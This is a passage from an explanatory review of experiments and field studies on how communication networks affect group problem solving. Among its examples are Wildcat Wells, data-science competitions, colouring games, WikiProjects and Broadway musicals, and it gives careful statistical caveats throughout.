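To track the whole group's exploration, He and colleagues measured the average distance between all pairs of players. It fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last, compared with about 52 for points placed at random. People therefore converged, but not completely. An average of 10 could mean that everyone was drilling around the same hill, or that 15 players were on one spot while the last was still searching 80 cells away.

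Mason and Watts's explanation is plausible, and Barkoczi and Galesic later showed in simulations that changing the copying rule can reverse the effect of the network. But the experiment does not show that inexact copying caused the result, because every human group was free to copy as it liked and none was required to copy exactly for comparison.

### 232 games or eight networks

The evidence that short paths help is also weaker than 232 games might suggest, because the games came from only 29 sessions, each with one game on every network. He and colleagues fitted a line to the results, in which earnings fell by 4.65 points per choice for each additional tie in a network's average path. The predicted difference between the networks with the shortest and longest average paths is about 7.8 points on the 100-point scale.

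A p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if path length had no effect. The p-value here was 0.010 when each game counted as one observation, as in Mason and Watts's original analysis. When He and colleagues averaged the games on each network and used the eight averages, it rose to 0.082, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

All 29 games on one network share its path length and every other feature of its shape, such as how many of a player's neighbours are also tied to each other. More games on the same network give a better estimate of how well groups do on it, but they cannot show which of these features is responsible. The same problem would arise in a survey of whether people who work in taller buildings are happier. Surveying 29 people in each of eight buildings produces 232 answers but only eight heights. If the tallest building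 also has an excellent canteen, all 29 people there may be happier because of it, and surveying another hundred of them would not separate the effect of the canteen from that of the height.

The eight networks are therefore the better unit of analysis for a claim about path length in general. With only eight, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is wide, from about −10 to +1. The data favour shorter paths somewhat and make a large advantage for longer ones unlikely, but they are also compatible with no effect. He and colleagues regard the two analyses as complementary and note that averaging discards real variation between sessions.

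### Data-science competitions

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) found the opposite of Mason and Watts. They recruited 180 people with some training in statistics for a series of online competitions. Participants predicted an outcome, such as a company's weekly sales, by choosing which of 11 or 14 variables to include in a statistical model. The score rewarded accuracy but penalised each added variable, so including all of them was a poor strategy.

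With 14 variables there are 16,384 possible models. To make the landscape rugged, Brackbill and Centola blended each variable with the next one in the data, so the value of including one could depend on whether the other was already in the model. They then scored every possible model by computer and found between 9 and 16 local optima in each data set.

Each of the eight trials compared a fully connected group with a ring in which people could see their two nearest neighbours on each side. Seven trials had groups of ten and one had groups of twenty. The two groups in a trial worked on the same problem from the same starting models. Members of the fully connected groups saw only their group's four best models, so that people in both networks had the same amount to look at.

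In each of 15 one-minute rounds, participants could add or remove one variable or copy a neighbour's entire model. The interface offered copying only if a neighbour had a better score. If a change made a model worse, the interface restored the previous one. Participants earned up to $10, depending on the quality of their final model.

Rings outperformed fully connected groups in all eight trials, both on the best model anyone found and on the group's average. The ring's best model was 20% better on average, on a scale from the group's starting average to the best possible model. Only rings found the best possible model, which they did in four trials. If the two networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight trials only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5^8).

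The fully connected groups led at first, with an average score 69% higher after the first round. In that round, 64% of their members copied the best model available, so most of each group had the same model. By the eighth round, 58% of people in the rings had a better model than anyone in the matching fully connected group, and by the end 84% did.

People in both networks spent practically the same share of rounds trying changes, but the rings found 36% more distinct models because their members tried changes to different models. The advantage came from where people searched, as it does in Lazer and Friedman's model.

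The eight trials used only three data sets. Five trials used the same sales data with the variables reordered, including all four trials in which the ring found the best model. As with Wildcat Wells, there were fewer distinct comparisons than games. The result is very consistent, but it covers only one pair of network shapes and a narrow range of problems.

### Why the results conflict

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

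| | Wildcat Wells | Data-science competitions |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | A point on a map | A set of variables |
| Copying | Players may drill at or near a neighbour's point | Participants copy an entire model, and only a better one |
| After a bad attempt | The player earns little that round and may go anywhere next | The interface restores the earlier model |
| Result that counts | Total over 15 rounds | Final model |
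| Ties per person | 3 in every network | 4 in the ring, 9 or 19 in the fully connected group |
| Average path length | 2.20 to 3.87 | 1.67 or 2.89 in the ring, 1 in the fully connected group |
| Better networks | Shorter paths | Longer paths |

The interface rules are the most likely explanation. In the data-science experiment, the interface undid any change that lowered the score, so once everyone in a group had the same locally optimal model, nobody could leave it. Wildcat Wells players, by contrast, could leave a hill at any time.

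Brackbill and Centola imposed these rules to test Lazer and Friedman's model under its own assumptions. Their result is good evidence that the prediction holds for people who search and copy in this way, but much weaker evidence about people who can combine two colleagues' ideas or temporarily accept a worse solution. Campbell and colleagues' simulations of partial copying support this caution.

In the seventh trial, unlike the others, participants could change as many variables as they wanted before submitting a model. They changed several variables in 22% of their decisions, but these changes succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 19.4% for single changes. The ring still outperformed the fully connected network. Brackbill and Centola also ran simulations in which agents sometimes jumped to a random solution. Fully connected groups did best when agents jumped 5% of the time, but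 they still did worse than the ring. Occasional larger changes may not be enough to remove the ring's advantage, though neither test allowed participants or agents to copy part of a model.

The way the experiments counted success probably explains less. A total over all rounds favours networks that do well early, and the fully connected groups started better. But most rings had begun to overtake them by the fifth of 15 rounds, so the rings would probably have won many of the trials on total score too. The payment rule could still have affected how people played. In Wildcat Wells, every attempt at an unknown spot risked a low payoff for that round, while a failed experiment in the data-science competition only used up a minute that could have been spent on something else.

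Time is an even less likely explanation. Both experiments had 15 rounds, and each group could test only a small share of the solutions. Sixteen players made at most 240 choices on a map of roughly 10,000 points, and ten participants could test at most 150 of 16,384 models. The kind of landscape may matter more. Nearby points on a map usually yield similar amounts, so a player who drills near a neighbour's good well is likely to do fairly well and may find a better spot. A model that differs from a good one in a single variable can be much worse if that variable's partner is missing.

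Both results could also be true even if people copied in the same way in both experiments. The fastest network in Wildcat Wells had an average path length of 2.20, which is longer than the 1.67 of the supposedly slow ring of ten. Seven of the eight data-science trials therefore compared full connection with a network that was faster than any Mason and Watts tried. Perhaps groups do best with moderately short paths, and do worse if everyone sees everything or if news takes very long to arrive. In Fang and colleagues' simulations of semi-isolated groups, performance also peaked between the extremes. The comparison between the experiments is rough, because the groups had different sizes and the fully connected ones also had many more ties. Running Wildcat Wells with fully connected groups would test the explanation directly.

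Brackbill and Centola also criticise the earlier experiments, including the number-guessing one, for letting players see several neighbours choose the same spot. This made it hard to tell whether people followed a solution because it scored well or because it was popular.

### Colouring and agreeing

In all these experiments, each player has a complete solution and could in principle work alone. Michael Kearns and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied groups whose members each control one part of a shared solution. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (2006), Kearns, Suri and Montfort gave 38 people one position each in a network. Everyone had to pick a colour that differed from the colours of all their neighbours. The problem resembles assigning rooms to seminars when those that overlap in time need different rooms.

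Players could change colour at any time and usually saw only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes to finish and could use only the smallest number of colours that made a solution possible. The groups solved 31 of 38 games. The last column of the table shows how many colour changes a simple program needed on the same networks. The program repeatedly picked a player whose colour matched a neighbour's and gave them a colour that no neighbour had, or a random one if no such colour was available.

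| Network of 38 | Colours | Average path length | Average time (seconds) | Games solved | Program's colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.76 | 144 | 5 of 6 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra ties | 2 | 5.63 | 121 | 7 of 7 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra ties | 2 | 3.34 | 66 | 6 of 6 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2 | 2.31 | 41 | 7 of 7 | 8,797 |
| Network with hubs, fewer ties | 3 | 2.63 | 220 | 2 of 6 | 1,744 |
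| Network with hubs, more ties | 4 | 2.08 | 155 | 4 of 6 | 4,703 |

An unsolved game counts as 300 seconds. Among the four networks built on a ring, people were faster on those with shorter paths, but the program had more difficulty on them. The network alone therefore cannot explain how difficult the task was.

The two networks with hubs were hard for people despite their short paths. They also needed more colours, so the comparison does not show that hubs were the cause. In some games, everyone could see the colours across the whole network. This helped people on the ring-based networks but not on those with hubs. On the networks with hubs, groups failed all four games with the full view and only two of the eight without it. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people or distracted them from their own part of the task.

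In 181 cases, players also deliberately created a conflict with a neighbour when they had none, and many said afterwards that they had done this to get the group out of a dead end. Neither Lazer and Friedman's agents nor Brackbill and Centola's participants could do this. People evidently use such moves to try to escape a local optimum when they are free to, though nobody knows how often it helped here.

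In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) then compared colouring with its opposite, a consensus game in which all 36 players had to settle on the same one of nine colours within three minutes. The same students played both games on the same 18 networks. To make the networks, the experimenters started with a chain of six cliques, each with six people who were all tied to one another, and randomly redirected anywhere from none to all of the ties within cliques. This replaced local ties with long-distance ones.

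As the share of long-distance ties grew, groups reached consensus faster but took longer to solve the colouring problem. They solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games, so the difference was almost entirely in speed. In the consensus game, members of each clique quickly agreed on a colour, but different cliques often chose different colours and then spent most of the time deadlocked. Long-distance ties help to prevent this. In the colouring game, a clique can largely settle its colours internally, and long-distance ties add conflicts with people elsewhere. Long-distance ties also had opposite effects on the two games when a simple program played them by always choosing the colour with the fewest conflicts.

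This result is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which shorter paths made colouring easier, because that experiment used only two colours. With two colours, the ring-based networks have just two solutions, and one player's colour determines everyone else's. If every second player around the ring swapped the names of the two colours, a correct colouring would become a consensus. The whole group therefore has to agree on one of two patterns, and short paths help it do so. A chain of cliques with more colours has many solutions, so distant parts of the network can settle their colours almost separately.

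A tie in these colouring games lets two people see each other's choices and makes those choices depend on each other, whereas an extra tie in Wildcat Wells only adds information. Redirecting ties can also change the minimum number of colours needed, so the networks in the colouring games may have differed in more than the distance between players.

Judd and colleagues also measured how soon neighbours adopted a player's colour and how early players settled on their own final colour. They assigned students to new positions at random in each game. In the colouring games, both measures varied more between students than the random assignment could explain. Players who changed colour less often tended to have more influence, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.51 depending on the game and the measure.

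## Experiments that vary when and what people share

A network diagram shows who can communicate with whom, but not when they communicate or what they can share. In Wildcat Wells and the data-science competitions, participants could see their neighbours' complete solutions and scores throughout the game. Other experiments have changed the timing of contact, let people choose their own ties, or separated the sharing of facts from the sharing of conclusions.

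### Breaks in contact

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling salesman problem. Each player had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes in every round after the first. In others, they saw them only every third round, starting with the fourth, or never.

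| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a player was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those rounds that led to an improvement | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

"Close" means having 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right before anyone in the group has found the shortest route.

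Average routes were about equally good with constant and intermittent contact. Without contact, their excess over the shortest possible distance was about 42% larger than with intermittent contact. The best route in each group was worst under constant contact, where the excess was about 33% larger than under intermittent contact. Best routes did not differ significantly between intermittent contact and no contact.

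The last two rows of the table help to explain this. Constant contact often brought people close to the shortest route, because anyone with a poor route could copy a better one. But all three players then tended to hold similar routes and rarely improved on them. After two rounds apart, players' routes differed more. A leader whose route was right in the north of the map could then, for example, borrow the southern part of a longer route that got the south right. Leaders in the intermittent groups improved most in rounds when they could see the others' routes, even though nobody had a better one to copy, and their routes became more like their neighbours'. This resembles the partial copying that helped agents in Campbell and colleagues' simulations.

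The experiment does not show that breaks are better than complete separation for finding the best route, because 48.3% and 44.1% are too close to tell apart. Comparing separately found routes at the end, as the superintendent could with 16 schedules, may therefore work just as well. The intermittent groups also had five rounds of contact instead of 16, so they may have benefited from less contact rather than from its spacing.

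In further trials, players could reload their own best route with one click, which removed most of the advantage of breaks. Their average routes improved, but they tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. Breaks seem to help only if people use them to explore, and most software makes it easy to return to earlier work.

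### Choosing whom to follow

People outside the laboratory can also change their ties. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020), groups of 12 estimated the correlation in a scatter plot in each of 20 rounds. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots and others got sparse or misleading ones. Each person's plot quality stayed the same except when the experimenters reshuffled it after round 10. Participants did not know about these differences. They made a guess, saw the guesses of up to three others and could then revise their own.

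In the first experiment, some groups had fixed ties, while members of other groups could choose whom to follow after seeing how well everyone had done. Free choice reduced the average person's error by 17% over the whole game, and by 36% in the second half of each ten-round period, when people had had time to find good sources. The average of all 12 guesses in the free-choice groups was 16% more accurate than the best person's guess in groups whose members worked alone.

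Followers gathered around accurate people, so the networks became more centralised, then slightly less so after the reshuffle. This depended on how much feedback participants received. In a second experiment, the correlation between a person's score and number of followers was 0.62 when participants saw everyone's results, 0.3 when they saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none. Even the best members gained from contact, so following the best person cannot fully explain the gains. People also tended to keep their first guess when it was accurate and to move towards others' guesses when it was not.

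Participants made estimates, which a group can improve by averaging, so the experiment does not test whether changing ties helps people escape a local optimum. Its design also made it unusually easy to choose whom to follow, because some people had better information for ten rounds in a row and participants saw the true answer after every round. In Almaatouq and colleagues' simulations, adding noise to the feedback reduced the benefit until the group did no better than unconnected individuals. A group that faces a question once and never learns the answer has little basis for choosing whom to follow.

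### Facts and theories

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, let people pass on facts and copy solutions, and measured the two separately. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Members searched a database of about 70 to 80 clues, one search a minute. They could send clues to their neighbours and look up their neighbours' current answers. Each person earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but nobody found out during the game which answers were correct.

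The experiment varied clustering, or how much a person's neighbours are tied to each other. The networks were four cliques of four joined in a loop, four cliques arranged as a hierarchy, a "rewired" version of the loop with some local ties replaced by shortcuts, and a plain ring.

| Network of 16 | Average ties per person | Average path length | Clustering (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques in a loop | 3.5 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
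| Cliques in a hierarchy | 3.4 | 2.81 | 0.73 |
| Rewired cliques | 3.6 | 1.99 | 0.30 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

People in the loop of cliques duplicated less of each other's searching. They made about four searches for each distinct fact the group found, and people in the rewired network made about 5% more. Jesse Shore's explanation, in Boston University's *Collaboration Has Its Limits*, is that people who can see what everyone on the team is doing can work on something else.

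The effect was the opposite for theories. The rewired network and the ring each produced about six more distinct answers than the loop of cliques, which produced about 35. People in clustered positions copied their neighbours' answers more often, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong one. People with more neighbours also copied more often, but they did not copy more wrong answers. Clustered people may copy more wrong answers because someone whose neighbours all talk to each other can hear the same mistaken conclusion from several of them and take the repetition as confirmation.

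Overall, the loop of cliques earned the most. The rewired network earned about 9% less and the ring about 17% less, while the hierarchy's earnings did not differ significantly from the loop's. The rewired network had the shortest average path, so shorter paths did not help here. Its comparison with the loop is the most informative because the two had almost the same number of ties, although the rewired network was also somewhat more centralised. By contrast, the ring had far fewer ties.

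This game favoured clustering because its main difficulty was finding clues. The number of distinct theories is also an imperfect measure of exploration, since people with too few clues may just make more wrong guesses. Shore and colleagues suggest using clustered networks to collect facts and sparser ones to interpret them, or letting people share raw information but keep their theories to themselves. The experiment tested neither arrangement.

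Sharing conclusions can also hide whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and three colleagues each have a separate clue that is three times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. Together the clues make the odds of guilt 27 to 1. If two of the colleagues are only repeating what the third told them, the odds are 3 to 1, but the three messages may read the same. In three multi-player experiments, *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (2024) found that a model that ignores such dependence between sources best described most people's judgements. If people passed on the clue itself and where it came from, the receiver could see that it was the same one.

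### Copying answers without learning to reason

A correct answer can spread through a network even if the people who adopt it could not have worked it out themselves. Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues tested this in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (2014), using three questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer.

| Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
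|---|---|---|
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days. When did it cover half? | Day 24 | Day 47 |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The answers are easy to check, which makes them highly demonstrable. For example, if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

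A hundred people took part in five sessions of 20. One session had no ties, and the others used a fully connected network, a random network, a network with hubs and a highly clustered network. Everyone answered each question five times, alone at first and then after seeing their neighbours' previous answers. They earned money for each correct answer but were not told which ones were correct.

People's first attempts did not improve significantly more from one question to the next in any of the four networks than in the session without ties (all p-values were above 0.28), as they should have if people had learned to distrust their first intuition. Within each question, however, answers improved significantly more than in that session in every network except the clustered one. People who were fewer steps from everyone else also tended to have more correct final answers (the correlation was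 0.38).

Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias". The result is suggestive, but each network had only one session, so a difference between two networks could come from the particular 20 people in each. Three questions also gave participants little time to learn, and they saw only their neighbours' answers. Someone who sees "5 cents" can check it but does not see how the neighbour came to doubt "10 cents", so a network that shared explanations might do better. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd (2018, *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*) found that information from others both helped and hurt people's chances of working out a general rule.

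### Combining separate discoveries

Some solutions require two discoveries that a group is unlikely to make if everyone follows the current leader. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) studied this problem with a game in which groups of six students mixed remedies for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 trials to earn as many points as possible. Each remedy combined three ingredients, and the six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations.

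The game worked as follows:

1. Two of the 56 combinations, each worth 48 points, gave the player a new ingredient, either A1 or B1.
2. The best remedy using A1 gave A2, and the best using A2 gave A3. The B line worked in the same way.
3. To get any further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

Under the scoring formula, even the worst remedy containing A1 was worth about 63 points. A player who had A1 would therefore lose points by going back to the starting ingredients to look for B1, and the loss grew with each step along the A line. Yet the best remedies needed both lines.

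In 12 groups, everyone could see everyone else's remedies. In another 12, players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

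All seven groups that found both A3 and B3 went on to combine them. In one group, a pair that had started on the B line got A1 from a visitor and reached A3 after one of its members visited a pair on the A line. The host pair got B3 from the same visit. Fully connected groups scored higher early on, but stopped finding better remedies after only 35 trials on average. In almost 70% of cases, their players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group was soon working on the same line.

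Separated pairs did not always follow different lines. In three of the five unsuccessful groups of pairs, all three pairs happened to follow the same line. If each pair picked a line by tossing a coin, this would be expected in a quarter of groups, or three of 12. In the other two unsuccessful groups, pairs started on different lines but converged after a visit revealed a remedy with a higher payoff.

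The design explains the contrast with Wildcat Wells, where a player could reach any point on the map in one move. It also leaves open whether people who can plan still need to be separated. Players could not talk to each other and did not know that there were two lines. A group that knew about both lines and could talk could stay fully connected and assign three people to each. Derex and Boyd note that copying was easy in their game, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills that nobody passes on. They therefore expect moderate contact to work best.

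### A hub when the evidence changes

Centralisation can also keep people partly separate. In a working paper, *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) tested this with a murder mystery. For the first five minutes, the available clues pointed to an innocent suspect. New clues then made it possible to identify the murderer, but fewer than 10% of participants did so in the next five minutes. At ten minutes, everyone received a clue that ruled out that suspect, and they had five more minutes to change their answer.

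The 1,620 participants worked in groups of nine, with 30 groups on each of six networks. They could search for clues, send messages and see their neighbours' answers. In a "core" network, three central people were tied to each other and to people on the edge, who were not tied to one another. In two variants, most ties between the core and the edge were one-way. For comparison, the researchers assembled artificial groups from participants who received nothing from anyone.

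| Network of nine | Average number correct | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Core, two-way ties | 4.4 | 4 |
| Core, mostly inward ties | 4.0 | 4 |
| Fully connected | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked cliques | 3.2 | 3 |
| No incoming ties | 3.2 | 3 |
| Core, mostly outward ties | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Members of fully connected groups often succeeded or failed together, so the median number of correct members was only one. The main advantage of the wheel groups was avoiding these shared failures. Their average was higher, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p between 0.05 and 0.1). Among the less successful groups, the wheel groups clearly did better.

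People at the edge of a wheel saw only the hub's answer, and matched it about 55% of the time. When people with eight neighbours saw all eight agree, they matched them 85% to 100% of the time. Edge members were therefore freer to act on a new clue. The hub saw more varied answers than a member of a fully connected group did, and was typically the third person to settle on the right one. Once the hub had done so, 64% of edge members who were still wrong corrected their answer, compared with 29% when the hub had not.

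This process needs information to travel both ways. When ties ran mostly outwards, people in the core could learn little from the edge, so they were right only 32% of the time, compared with 57% for the hub of a wheel. When ties ran mostly inwards, people in the core were right 49% of the time but had few ways to tell anyone. *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), the published version, likewise concludes that centralisation helped only when information could flow both ways.

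The wheel is shaped like a one-level tree, but everyone in it worked on the whole mystery and shared clues and complete answers, not sub-questions. The interface showed the hub all eight neighbours' answers at once, which probably reduced the saturation that slowed hubs in the 1950s experiments. The hub was a randomly chosen participant with no authority over the others. A manager in the same position might be slower to give up a favourite theory, and subordinates might hesitate to contradict it.

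## Field studies of working groups

Field researchers study groups that already exist, such as Wikipedia editors, project teams in companies and the people who put on Broadway musicals. These groups work on real tasks for months or years, and their members largely choose whom to talk to. In most network experiments, by contrast, strangers work together for an hour or less, and the experimenter chooses their ties.

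The main weakness of field data is that people choose whom they work with. If groups with many ties perform better, the ties may have helped, but success may also have made people keener to work together, or a good manager may have produced both. Conversely, a team in trouble may call extra meetings, making communication look harmful even if the meetings help. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as group size, but not for unmeasured ones.

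### WikiProjects

A WikiProject is a community of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on one theme, such as philosophy. *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (Platt and Romero, 2018) used edits from 2006 to 2015 to compare each project's network with the quality of its articles. The analysis of quality covers 1,179 projects and leaves out the 183 largest, whose networks took too long to measure.

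They had no record of who had learned from whom, so they inferred it. If Alice edited an article and Bob edited the same article later, they drew a tie from Alice to Bob. This makes some sense, because later editors can see earlier editors' work. But the rule also connects people who edited a page years apart and never noticed each other. A single article with 100 editors creates at least 4,950 ties (100 × 99 / 2), even if most of them made only minor corrections.

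Platt and Romero measured performance as the share of a project's articles that had reached "good" or "featured" status, which depends on Wikipedia-wide standards. They also measured efficiency, a term they use for how few edits a project needed to raise an article by one grade on the project's own scale, rather than for anything related to path length.

The table shows how both measures varied with three features of the network. A value of −0.33 means that projects one standard deviation higher on a feature were about a third of a standard deviation lower on the measure, after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

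| Network feature | Performance | Efficiency (reaching grade B) |
|---|---|---|
| More ties per editor | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Longer average path | −0.33 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Ties more concentrated in a few editors | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The last row is the least reliable, because the direction of that association changed when Platt and Romero analysed the data in other ways.

The better projects therefore had short paths but few ties per editor. The model holds constant the number of editors, the number of articles and the average number of editors per article, so an editor has fewer ties mainly when the same people edit several articles together.

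The path-length result agrees with Wildcat Wells, where every player had the same number of ties. The result for number of ties is closer to that of the data-science competitions, where the more successful rings had fewer ties. Path length and number of ties may therefore have separate effects, which would explain part of the conflict between the two experiments.

However, differences between the articles could explain the whole pattern. A popular or controversial topic attracts many passing editors, who add ties, and its articles may be harder to bring up to standard. A few committed editors who take one article after another through review would produce few ties and many good articles, but the articles would be good because of the editors' commitment, not the network. Platt and Romero describe their analysis as purely correlative.

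They also simulated a group that, like Wikipedia's editors, has only one current version of its solution. Each agent cares about a few choices on an NK landscape, and the agents who care about a choice vote on it. With more ties per agent, the group took longer to settle, which fits the lower efficiency of WikiProjects with more ties. But it ended with slightly better solutions, so the simulation does not explain why WikiProjects with fewer ties had better articles.

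### Teams at work

*Ties, Leaders, and Time in Teams* (Balkundi and Harrison, 2006) combined 37 studies of 3,098 teams, from bomber crews to management consultants. The average team had eight members. The original researchers typically identified ties by asking people whom they went to for advice or who their friends were. A team's density is the share of all possible ties that exist, so a team of six with ten of its 15 possible ties has a density of 0.67.

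| Feature of the network | Studies | Teams | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser advice ties | 17 | 2,442 | 0.15 |
| Denser friendship ties | 9 | 515 | 0.22 |
| Leader with more ties in the team | 13 | 505 | 0.29 |
| Team with more ties to other teams | 10 | 440 | 0.13 |

These associations are small. A correlation of 0.15 means that density accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance. About half of the teams behind that correlation came from a single study of 1,245 teams.

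The timing of the measurements gives some evidence about cause. The average correlation was 0.28 in 12 studies that measured the network first and performance later, and 0.09 in 12 that measured performance first. Most of the association is therefore probably not due to the effect of success on the network. But capable people might both form ties early and perform well later, and none of the field studies assigned networks at random.

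The meta-analysis found that groups whose members talk to one another tend to perform better, as did Marvin Shaw's tally of laboratory results on harder tasks. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about the danger of copying, because advice and friendship are different from seeing a colleague's complete solution and its score.

Balkundi and Harrison also found that network structure mattered less in teams whose members knew each other and their task well. This resembles Burgess's experiment, in which the performance gap between networks closed with practice. But in *Structural Versus Individual Perspectives on the Dynamics of Group Performance* (2005), Lin, Yang and colleagues found that structure predicted the performance of 45 project groups better at a later stage than at an earlier one. How long structure matters may depend on whether a team's work becomes routine.

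The result for leaders does not necessarily support centralised networks, because a leader's number of ties does not show whether the network is centralised. In a group of five, the leader has four ties both at the centre of a wheel and in a fully connected network. The other four members talk to each other only in the fully connected network.

Cummings and Cross (2003), in *Structural properties of work groups and their consequences for performance*, studied 182 work groups at a global organisation. Groups performed worse when their communication was hierarchical, when they had a tightly connected core and a loosely connected edge, or when their leaders linked members who had no ties to each other. These associations remained after adjusting for how much the group communicated on average. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe what appears to be the same sample, drawn from a telecommunications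 company with more than 100,000 employees. About 73% of group members answered the survey, so the measured networks probably lack some ties.

The two sets of results are compatible if teams do best when the leader has ties to everyone and the members also have ties to each other. In Leavitt's wheel, the other members have ties only to the person at the center.

The findings on hierarchy conflict with the results of Shore, Bernstein and Jang's murder mystery game, in which centralised groups did better on average than fully connected ones. But that game began with misleading clues, which work groups may face less often. Poor performance may also have produced the hierarchy, for example if managers took over coordination because a group was failing, or if people ended up at the edge of the network because they contributed little.

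Experiments on larger organisations can help separate these explanations. In *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems*, Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) followed 76 systems, each made up of several teams, over three rounds of work. They concluded that placing the teams under a central leadership team helped the systems learn but hindered their success in other ways.

### Broadway musicals

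Team members also have ties to people outside the team, which can affect how ideas move through an industry. Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, studied the composers, directors and other artists behind 474 Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989. Two artists had a tie if they had worked on the same show. In an average year, the network had about 500 active artists with 29 ties each.

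Uzzi and Spiro gave each year's network a score, Q, for how far it combined tight clusters with short paths:

Q = (actual clustering / random clustering) / (actual path length / random path length).

The random values come from a network with the same team sizes and the same number of shows per artist, but with artists assigned to teams at random. In 1947, clustering was 4.15 times the random value and the average path was 1.37 times as long, so Q was about 3.0. A high Q means that teams overlap heavily and the same people often work together again.

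Musicals did best at intermediate values of Q. Compared with shows at the lowest Q, about 1.4, shows were about 2.5 times as likely to make a profit at a Q of about 2.6 and about three times as likely to get favourable reviews at a Q of 2.3. Uzzi and Spiro argue that too few links between teams keep good ideas from spreading, while too many leave everyone with the same ideas.

The evidence for the first half of this curve is much stronger than for the second. Q was above 2.6 only from 1945 to 1949, so the apparent financial harm from too much connection rests on 70 shows from those five years. Uzzi and Spiro also looked at 1919 to 1930, when Q averaged 4.8 and about 90% of new shows flopped, compared with about 75% when Q was near its best value in the later period. They call this evidence circumstantial because they lacked the data to adjust for other differences between the two periods.

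The main rival explanation for the rest of the curve is that other conditions changed over the same period. Q fell from 3.0 in 1948 to 1.4 in 1972, while television and Hollywood were drawing away artists and audiences and the theatre district was becoming less safe. Uzzi and Spiro adjusted for factors including ticket prices, economic growth and each team's past success. But there are only 45 yearly networks, and neighbouring years share many ties, so the network's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

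The Broadway curve has the same shape as the one in Fang and colleagues' simulation of semi-isolated groups, and both results concern links between teams. Whether a team's members had worked together before did not reliably predict a show's financial success.

### Communication that follows the product

These network measures don't account for which people need to talk. If the size of a car's brakes limits the design of its wheels, a tie between the brake and wheel engineers is more useful than one between the brake and radio engineers. According to the mirroring hypothesis, an organisation's ties will match the dependences between the parts of what it makes. In computer science, this idea is known as Conway's law, after a 1968 article arguing that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures.

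*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies, counting communication, a shared workplace and a shared employer as ties. Among 50 studies that examined whether ties matched dependencies in companies and industries, 70% found a strong match, 22% a partial match and 8% no match.

Another 64 studies of companies looked at performance. The table counts their findings, and a few studies appear more than once.

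| Do ties match the dependences? | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 6 |
| Partly | 20 | 0 |
| No | 13 | 10 |

Mirrored organisations did well in 78% of the findings about them, compared with 57% for unmirrored ones. This modestly supports the hypothesis, though the selection of cases could explain some of the difference. Colfer and Baldwin note that management researchers often look for successful companies to study, which may be why no partly mirrored organisation performed poorly.

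The ten failures among unmirrored organisations all occurred because the company divided its work as if the parts were independent, then discovered dependences between them. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers. It moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai made a similar change more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. These cases fit the simulations by Rivkin and Siggelkow, in which departments could safely work separately only if there were no dependences between them. But the simulated departments faced a fixed and known division of choices, whereas Ford had to discover where the dependences were.

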